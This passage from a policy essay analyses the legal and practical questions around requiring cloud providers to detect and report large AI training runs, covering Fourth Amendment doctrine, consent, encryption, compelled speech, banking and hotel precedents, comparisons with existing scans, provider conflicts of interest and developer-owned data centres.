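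Chip-hours remain much easier for the government to obtain. The Court treated location data differently from bank and telephone records mainly because location data reveals a great deal about a person's private life and because people do not really choose to share it when they use a phone. A bill for 4,000 chips reveals little about anyone's private life, and Tarn negotiated for those chips with the company that sends the bill.

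The law is less clear on more detailed usage records. Phone carriers also keep location records for their own business, and most customers never look at them, yet *Carpenter* protected those records because of what they reveal. Performance counters that tracked every stage of Tarn's work could expose trade secrets, though not anyone's personal life. The Supreme Court also declined to exempt a few hours of location data from Fourth Amendment protection, so if a court did protect performance-counter readings, a provider could not rely on brief collection to avoid the problem.

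Lower courts applied the third-party doctrine broadly before *Chatrie*. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to a 2025 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. That ruling is harder to reconcile with *Chatrie*, but it shows how much courts can differ on data that seems quite personal. Courts are likely to be less protective of a company's electricity use.

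Foreign customers, the main target of US proposals so far, may have weaker claims. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen with no voluntary ties to the United States when American agents searched his homes in Mexico. A foreign company that rents chips in Virginia has a stronger connection to the country, so the case does not settle its rights. But a law limited to foreign customers abroad would be easier to defend than one that covered American companies like Tarn.

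### Whether customers have consented

The police don't need a warrant to search someone who has freely consented. Some courts have found consent in a provider's terms of service. Lu describes *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), in which a federal court in California held that a OneDrive user had agreed to Microsoft's scan by accepting terms that let the company examine private folders to enforce its rules.

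Other courts are reluctant to treat standard terms in this way. In *Lowers*, Google's policy warned users that it might analyse their content to detect illegal material. Thacker compared this to a hotel, where guests know that housekeepers will enter their rooms but do not expect the police to follow. The Eleventh Circuit had earlier held, however, that FedEx customers lost any expectation of privacy because the company had told them not to send cash and that it might open their packages. Thacker found that reasoning unpersuasive.

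Consent also depends on the policy's wording. In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a federal court in New York found consent in a policy that made clear the provider would actively help the police, but not in one that mentioned law enforcement only in passing. According to Lu, none of the three largest cloud providers says in its terms that it will monitor customers' content for law enforcement.

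A contract for thousands of AI chips could say so explicitly. Tarn's lawyers would read it, so Tarn could not claim, as an ordinary user might, that it had not read the terms. But if Congress required every provider to include the clause, Tarn could reply that it had no real choice. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work Lu draws on, would avoid this argument because he thinks terms of service should be irrelevant to consent.

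### How encryption affects a customer's claim

A customer who encrypts its data has deliberately tried to keep others out. Many legal scholars compare encryption to a locked container, and Lu cites a court that likened encrypted files to items in an opaque container. Confidential computing strengthens the comparison because it locks out even the provider. It would be hard to argue that Tarn had voluntarily shared its training code with a company that could not read it.

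Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared encrypted text to text in a foreign language or a private code. In his view, if the government lawfully has the text, it may try to understand it, and the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected against that. His critics reply that an encryption key excludes people as a lock does, because nobody can realistically guess a modern key, even though anyone can learn a language.

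Kerr's argument would be of limited help to the government in Tarn's case because it concerns what officials may do with encrypted text they already hold. A monitoring law would first have to give officials or the provider access to Tarn's machines. *Chatrie* also suggests that stored documents can be private without encryption. Encryption would still help Tarn show that it had not consented to inspection and that inspecting its work was not part of the provider's normal business.

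### Compelled reports and compelled code

The First Amendment claim belongs mainly to the provider. The Constitution protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak, and a company required to file a report is in a sense being made to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of such requirements for businesses. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome.

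Lu thinks that names, payment details, training times and amounts of computing would pass this test. Providers already collect most of this information, and several appeals courts accept a wide range of government interests as sufficient, which would almost certainly include national security.

A duty to report how dangerous a model might be is harder to defend. The 2024 proposal left unclear how to determine whether a model could help with cyberattacks. To file such a report, Tarn's provider might have to guess the purpose of a half-trained model that it could not inspect. Lu argues that this guess would be a judgement rather than a plain fact, so a court might apply a stricter test. Congress could reduce the problem by asking providers for the number of operations and leaving officials to judge the danger.

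An order to break encryption would raise a different objection, that it compels speech. Apple argued this in 2016, after a judge ordered it to write software to help the FBI get past the security features of an iPhone that a gunman had used. The FBI found another way into the phone, so the courts never fully resolved the question.

Several courts have held that computer code can be speech, although many distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. Lu argues that encryption at a cloud provider does both, because the provider has publicly promised privacy and the code carries out that promise. An order to build a way around the encryption would make the provider contradict itself. The government would then have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu doubts that it could, since a general backdoor would expose every customer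 to find a few, and determined customers could add their own encryption.

This is the least certain part of Lu's analysis. Most people would regard a decryption tool as machinery, and a court might too. Since 1994, Congress has required telephone companies to design their networks so that police with legal authority can intercept calls, which is also a duty to build something for surveillance. But that law does not make a company decrypt a customer's messages unless the company supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. A similar limit for cloud providers would leave Tarn's confidential machines closed to inspection.

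Lu recommends that lawmakers ask for objective measurements and use technology that can confirm compliance without revealing the underlying data. She acknowledges that the facts that are easiest to report may not be the best indicators of danger.

### Banks, hotels and lobster boats

Supporters of monitoring can point out that the government already makes many businesses keep records on their customers. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must keep records of customers' transactions and report large cash payments. The Supreme Court upheld these rules in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), reasoning that banks take part in the transactions they report and that making a bank keep a record is not in itself a search. Two justices in the majority warned that extending the reporting rules significantly could raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records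 can reveal a person's activities and beliefs.

Congress did extend the system, and banks must now run programmes to detect suspicious transactions and report them to the Treasury. They therefore have a duty to look as well as to report. This system has operated for decades and is a much closer model for AI monitoring than CSAM scanning. A cloud provider is a party to the sale of chip-hours just as a bank is a party to a deposit, so a law that made providers add up each customer's chip-hours and report the largest totals would have a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge.

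The government would still need a fair procedure for inspecting the provider's own records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to police on demand. Hotel owners challenged the inspection rule, but not the duty to keep records, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because an owner who refused could be arrested before getting a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. An AI law could provide that chance by letting officials demand records through a subpoena that the provider could contest. *Patel* also shows that providers could sue to stop an inspection rule, as the hotel owners did, instead of waiting for a criminal case like most defendants in the CSAM cases.

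Officials can sometimes inspect businesses in a few "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, even though they need licences and must follow many rules. Cloud computing would be difficult to add based on export controls alone.

Lower courts have sometimes gone further. Maine requires lobster fishers with federal permits to carry a GPS tracker that reports their boat's position at all times, even when they are not fishing. The First Circuit upheld this rule as an administrative search in November 2025, according to the fishers' petition for Supreme Court review in SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on March 23, 2026* (2026). If the decision stands, Congress could cite it to support a licensing system that made constant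 metering a condition of a frontier developer's licence.

These precedents mostly concern a regulated business's own conduct, not what its customers store with it. A bank must report a large cash deposit, but that does not entitle the police to open the customer's safe-deposit box. In *Snitko v. United States* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching hundreds of customers' boxes at a private vault company in Beverly Hills. The agents' warrant allowed them to seize the racks of boxes but did not authorise a criminal search of their contents.

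## Does looking for training runs differ in kind from existing scans?

Courts could uphold a duty to report chip-hours even if it required providers to do something new. Supporters of monitoring can argue that it would only extend what providers already do about cryptomining, malware and CSAM. Opponents can reply that those scans detect theft and other crimes, whereas training a model is ordinary business.

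### The case for continuity

Providers already work out what kind of job a customer is running from the pattern it leaves in machine readings. Large and small commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often use readings from clusters and individual machines to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research on how they analyse such records. To classify a job as training, a provider would use the same records for a new purpose.

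Providers also police lawful activity. Microsoft and Google restricted cryptocurrency mining by contract, though no law required them to, and they could restrict training above a certain size in the same way.

Looking for a large training run would require a provider to examine less customer content than file matching does. Software has to read a photograph to match it, but the cloud provider for Tarn Labs, the imaginary developer, can use the bill alone to work out the largest run Tarn could have carried out. The search would also affect fewer people. A photo-scanning service examines millions of innocent users' pictures to find a few illegal ones, whereas a provider looking for frontier training could ignore everyone who had never rented thousands of chips.

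Governments already require other businesses to screen their customers. Heim and colleagues give the example of airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. Nearly all the passengers they check have done nothing wrong, and the purpose is public safety rather than the airline's profits.

### The case for a difference

Training is lawful, and providers usually welcome it. A large training run probably belongs to one of a provider's best customers, whereas a cryptocurrency miner is probably spending someone else's money.

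There is also no list of known harmful training runs, as there is for mining programs and abuse images, and a large run is not necessarily harmful.

A search for training would also put the customer in a different position. A mining alert helps the customer who receives it, but Tarn would be the target of the search and would gain nothing from the result.

Finally, fraud checks and malware scans protect the provider's service and its users. A provider that scans for training runs would instead be enforcing someone else's limit on training, which would serve a public policy such as slowing AI development until safety research catches up.

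The table sets these features side by side. The last column describes a scan that providers do not yet carry out.

| | Mining | Malware | Known CSAM | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legality** | Lawful in the US and most of Europe, but some contracts restrict it | Using it against others is a crime | Illegal to possess | Lawful, and the main providers' standard policies set no size limit |
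| **What the provider reads** | Memory, network look-ups or usage records | Memory, copies of disks or network look-ups | Every picture it checks | Bills and usage records, unless it wants to know what the model is for |
| **Certainty of a match** | High for known programs, but a match doesn't show who authorised them | High for known programs | High with a strict threshold and human review | High for total chip-hours; unmeasured for a single frontier run |
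| **Who is protected** | Whoever pays for the machines | The customer and other internet users | Abused children | The public, if the model would be dangerous |
| **Who benefits commercially** | The provider and the customer | The provider and the customer | The provider, through its reputation | Possibly rival developers; the provider may lose sales |
| **Who is told** | Usually the customer | Usually the customer | NCMEC, then the police | A government or an auditor |

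None of the four differences separates looking for training runs from every existing scan. Like training, cryptocurrency mining is lawful. A user who uploads CSAM is the target of the search, as was Charles Parks when his providers questioned his bills. Companies use classifiers to look for abuse images that are not yet on any list. Scanning for CSAM also serves a public purpose, even if it helps a company's reputation.

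A search for training runs would report a customer's lawful activity to an outside authority, which no existing scan does. Providers report CSAM to an outside body because the material is illegal. Cryptocurrency mining is lawful, and providers that detect it usually tell only the customer.

Congress could change that by making it an offence to carry out a training run above a set limit without declaring it. Reporting such a run would then be more like reporting other offences. But a provider that can see only chip-hours would still have to report some customers who had stayed within the law.

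Mistakes about training runs would also be harder to correct. A reviewer can check a hash match by looking at the picture, and a customer can say whether it installed a mining program. With a suspected training run, the customer knows the answer but is also the suspect, so the provider may not be able to trust what it says.

The biggest difference is in commercial incentives. Providers look for miners without being legally required to, but a provider that looked hard for large training runs could lose its biggest customers to a competitor that didn't. Voluntary scanning for mining is therefore poor evidence that providers would look for training without a legal duty, or look carefully if they had one.

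### Microsoft's review of the Israeli military

A recent Microsoft investigation resembles looking for training runs more closely than any of the routine scans do. In August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, obtained through mass surveillance, on Microsoft Azure. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

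Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees the following month in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had not accessed the customer's content. The investigators used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including information about the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

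The inquiry ended in June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* repeats that neither the company, its lawyers nor their technical advisers looked at the ministry's content. This is Microsoft's own account, but its critics do not dispute it. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) treats not examining the content as the review's main weakness, because nobody established what the military had stored or how it had used it.

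The case counts against part of the argument that looking for training runs differs in kind from existing scans. The ministry was both a paying customer and the target of the investigation, and Microsoft used business records to uphold a human rights policy rather than to protect its machines. A provider could enforce a limit on training in much the same way if its contract contained one.

But in May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an earlier review, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. More precise allegations from the *Guardian*, not its business records, led Microsoft to open the second review. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The records helped to confirm an accusation, which is easier than finding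 a violation that nobody has reported.

These records also contained more than usage totals. A storage total doesn't show whether a customer is storing phone calls or satellite pictures, but emails between the customer and the engineers helping it may mention what the storage is for. Tarn's provider would have similar messages from negotiating the sale of 4,000 chips. Those messages could reveal more about Tarn's plans than its power use does, without anyone reading its code.

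Microsoft didn't have to report the ministry to an authority, and it gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms. Its summary also cites reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. According to The Decoder, the *Guardian*'s sources said the cloud was Amazon's. If only one provider limited training, a developer could likewise move to another.

### A notice based on chip-hours

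How much a search for training differs from existing practice depends on what the provider has to examine. The least intrusive design would require a notice when a customer's billed usage passed a fixed number of chip-hours. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that providers can already monitor each customer's computing through standard billing. According to a United Nations brief (2025), computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it depends on large physical facilities.

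Suppose the law aims to catch runs above 10^25 operations. A chip with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour at 40% utilisation, so such a run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. Tarn uses 96,000 chip-hours a day and would reach that total on day 73 of its 90 days. To allow for higher utilisation, lawmakers could assume that the chips always run at full speed. This would lower the trigger to 2.8 million chip-hours, which Tarn would reach on day 29. The lower trigger gives officials two months' warning, but it also covers many more customers whose work has nothing to do with frontier AI.

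The notice would reveal very little about the biggest developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If one provider had supplied all of it, OpenAI would have passed the 6.9 million chip-hour mark in about four hours. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A chip-hour notice is therefore most useful for finding newcomers like Tarn. Officials already know that OpenAI trains large models, and would have to ask it about particular runs.

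Customers could also try to stay below the trigger, as bank customers sometimes do by splitting a large payment to avoid a report, which is known as structuring. Tarn could train for 18 days at each of five providers, using 1.7 million chip-hours at each, and no provider would have to send a notice. A rule that also counted how many chips a customer held at once would catch this.

Adding up a customer's compute use most resembles providers' existing practices of setting quotas and checking large unpaid bills. It doesn't involve scanning anything the customer stores or runs. Sending the total to someone other than the customer goes beyond those practices, and the closest precedent for it is banks' reports of large cash payments. Egan and Heim also modeled their identity checks on banking.

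### Classifying jobs from usage records

A provider could go further and use power, network and chip readings to estimate whether a customer was training a model. Solanas and colleagues tried something similar when they used billing measurements to find cryptocurrency miners, and providers already do similar analysis to run their data centres efficiently. Such an estimate would spare customers such as weather forecasters from a misleading notice.

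The new element is how the provider uses the result. A data-centre engineer who mistakes inference for training may set up the machines badly, but a provider that makes the same mistake in a report may prompt a government investigation. Customers would also have a reason to disguise their work, which they don't have when the provider is only trying to improve the service.

Heim and colleagues suggest ways to limit the intrusion. A provider could monitor riskier work continuously and only spot-check the rest. It could keep the readings to itself and report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It could also refuse to supply enough chips for a very large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government, much as an airline checks a passport before letting a passenger board.

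That last arrangement departs less from current practice, because customers already have to request large allocations of chips. It would also be more open, because Tarn would know what it had to declare before it started, instead of learning months later that a classifier had flagged it.

### Scanning memory for training software

Google could adapt its mining scanner to look for training software by adding signatures for programs such as PyTorch, a free library that developers commonly use to build AI models. Technically, this is the closest of the four designs to an existing scan, since Google would use the same tool with a longer list of signatures.

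Detecting PyTorch would tell the provider little. Suppose 20,000 customers use PyTorch and 20 of them are training models above the legal threshold. A scanner that detected PyTorch perfectly would flag all 20,000, and only one alert in 1,000 would identify a customer training above the threshold. Many people use the library only to run finished models.

The provider could narrow the search by scanning only customers with very large bills, but it already suspects those customers of training, so finding PyTorch would add little to the evidence from their bills and a classifier. To learn the model's size, the scanner would have to read the program's settings, such as the number of parameters. Those settings are among the things a developer most wants to keep from competitors.

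Google's customers can turn off its mining scan, whereas a compulsory scan for training runs would remove that choice. It would also have to deal with confidential computing and Amazon's Nitro system. Scanning memory is much more intrusive than classifying workloads from usage records, and it measures a run no better unless it reads deeply into the customer's work.

### Inspecting data or weights

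The most intrusive design would let the provider examine training data or the model itself. This design resembles hash matching for CSAM, in which software also reads customers' stored files.

For nearly all pictures, hash matching reveals only that they are not on the list of known images. Judging what a new model can do is a different task, because someone would have to study its training data or run tests on it. The inspector would learn a great deal about every developer, including those that had followed the rules.

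Identifying what kind of data a model is trained on is the one purpose that bills and power readings can't serve. President Biden's 2023 order set special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic codes, because they might help someone design a dangerous organism. A provider can't tell from chip-hours whether a model is being trained on such data. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal created the same problem because it depended partly on a model's abilities. Lu argues that complying with it could have required information about training data.

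Even so, Heim and colleagues call direct access to customers' code and data "not acceptable", although they favour a large role for providers. They would prefer developers to prove particular facts through confidential computing. Until that works, officials who need to know what a model can do could ask the developer, which has the answer and can run the tests.

### Would the search spread to other targets?

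Opponents may accept a modest search for training runs but fear what it would lead to. Apple gave the best-known version of this argument when it explained why it had dropped its own scanning plan.

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would scan photos being uploaded to iCloud for known CSAM. The user's phone would compare each photo with a list of hashes, and Apple's staff would review an account only after about 30 matches. Child-safety groups praised the plan, but privacy advocates objected that governments would ask Apple to look for other material. Apple promised to refuse such requests. It paused the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

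By the following summer, Apple had adopted its critics' argument. In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, Apple (2023) wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". It asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity or religious persecution, and warned that a system built for one government could lead other governments to make their own demands.

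The technical part of this argument is sound. Hash-matching software works the same way whatever pictures are on its list, and users cannot tell from the hashes what those pictures show. Since then, Britain's new codes have recommended hash matching for terrorist material as well as CSAM, and Congress has extended the US reporting duty to trafficking and enticement. Scanning has spread to new targets, though in these cases lawmakers or regulators made the change in public. However, Congress has not extended the reporting duty to drugs, and the EU's latest exemption excludes encrypted messages.

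Companies can also come under pressure to scan because others do. West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026 for failing to detect CSAM on iCloud. The state wants a court to order Apple to adopt effective detection, according to MacRumors' *Apple Sued by West Virginia for Allegedly Allowing CSAM Distribution Through iCloud* (2026). The state attorney general's office, in *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*, contrasts Apple's 267 reports in 2023 with Google's 1.47 million. That case is continuing in state court, but a federal judge dismissed a separate suit by two individuals in July 2026. She held that no existing law requires companies to look for CSAM and that any change was up to lawmakers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

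The danger of expansion is much greater for some ways of finding training runs than for others. Officials could lower the threshold for a count of chip-hours or use the totals for another purpose, such as taxation or export control, but they couldn't use them to search for political opinions, because the totals don't reveal what a customer has written. A memory scanner is easier to misuse, because once providers had to run one on every machine, a government could add signatures for encryption tools or software that evades censorship.

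Apple also warned that scanning tools would give data thieves something new to exploit. That concern applies strongly to model weights, because a tool that could read every developer's weights would be one of the most valuable targets in the industry, even if the provider never misused it.

Lawmakers could reduce the risk by naming the permitted measurements in the statute and requiring a new vote to add others. They could also set an expiry date, as the EU did for message scanning. These limits would be fairly convincing for chip-hours, because an outsider can see what kind of number the provider reports, but less so for a secret list of signatures.

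### Providers that invest in or compete with their customers

Cloud providers have commercial stakes in the AI companies they would inspect, so they aren't neutral. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes how the parent companies of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the businesses that rent from them. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, rents chips to it and develops competing models.

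A cloud provider that competes with its AI customers has a reason to monitor their usage too closely. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers and reported in January 2025 that providers may gain sensitive information by monitoring these customers' usage. In internal documents, one provider described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what AI developers would need in future years. A duty to classify training jobs would give providers a legal reason to collect more of this information.

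A provider that invests in an AI developer has a reason to overlook that developer's training runs. According to public reports collected by the FTC, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google, both of which held shares in Anthropic. A provider that stopped a run by such a customer would lose sales and reduce the value of its investment. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in these partnerships.

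Google has little comparable reason to ignore a thief who mines cryptocurrency in a customer's account. This also makes the existing scans a weak guide, since they show that providers can find things they want to find.

Independent companies are also hard to find. SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, rents computing power to Anthropic, and a ProMarket article raises the question of what happens to competition when one AI company supplies another with something essential. Lawmakers could not avoid the problem by giving the job to the chip maker NVIDIA, because it has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the cloud provider CoreWeave.

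The best reply is to leave the provider little to decide. If the law sets a reporting threshold in chip-hours, a provider that has invested in a customer can't excuse that customer without falsifying its bills, and a provider that competes with a customer learns nothing new. An auditor could compare the bills with records of electricity use and chip purchases. Classification leaves more room for favouritism, because someone has to choose how suspicious a job must be before the provider reports it. An outside body could set that level for every provider.

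Employees could also expose false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme. After its review of the Israeli military's contracts, Microsoft opened a channel for staff to report misuse of its technology anonymously. But an internal channel is of limited use if the company wants to hide something, so staff would need a way to contact the regulator directly.

### Developers that own their machines

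A provider can monitor only its customers, but several leading developers train on machines that belong to their own corporate group. Microsoft acknowledged in its review that it similarly could not see how the Israeli military used its own servers or other cloud providers.

Epoch AI estimates the computing power that five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalent H100 chips:

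| Developer | Estimated computing power | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Own group |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, account for about 48% of the total computing power. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, but a rule that covered only rented machines would probably have missed about half of the total. It could also encourage developers to build their own data centres.

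Lawmakers could avoid this gap by placing the duty on whoever operates a large cluster, whether or not anyone rents it, as Heim and colleagues recommend. The duty would fall on a manageable number of companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Scans of customers are hardly a precedent for detecting in-house training, because a company training its own model has no customer to scan. Amazon's search of its own training data for CSAM is closer, since the company examined its own work and reported the results to an outside body, NCMEC. But NCMEC could not check those reports. A company that reported on its own training runs would have to supply records that someone else could verify, such as readings from an electricity meter it did not control.
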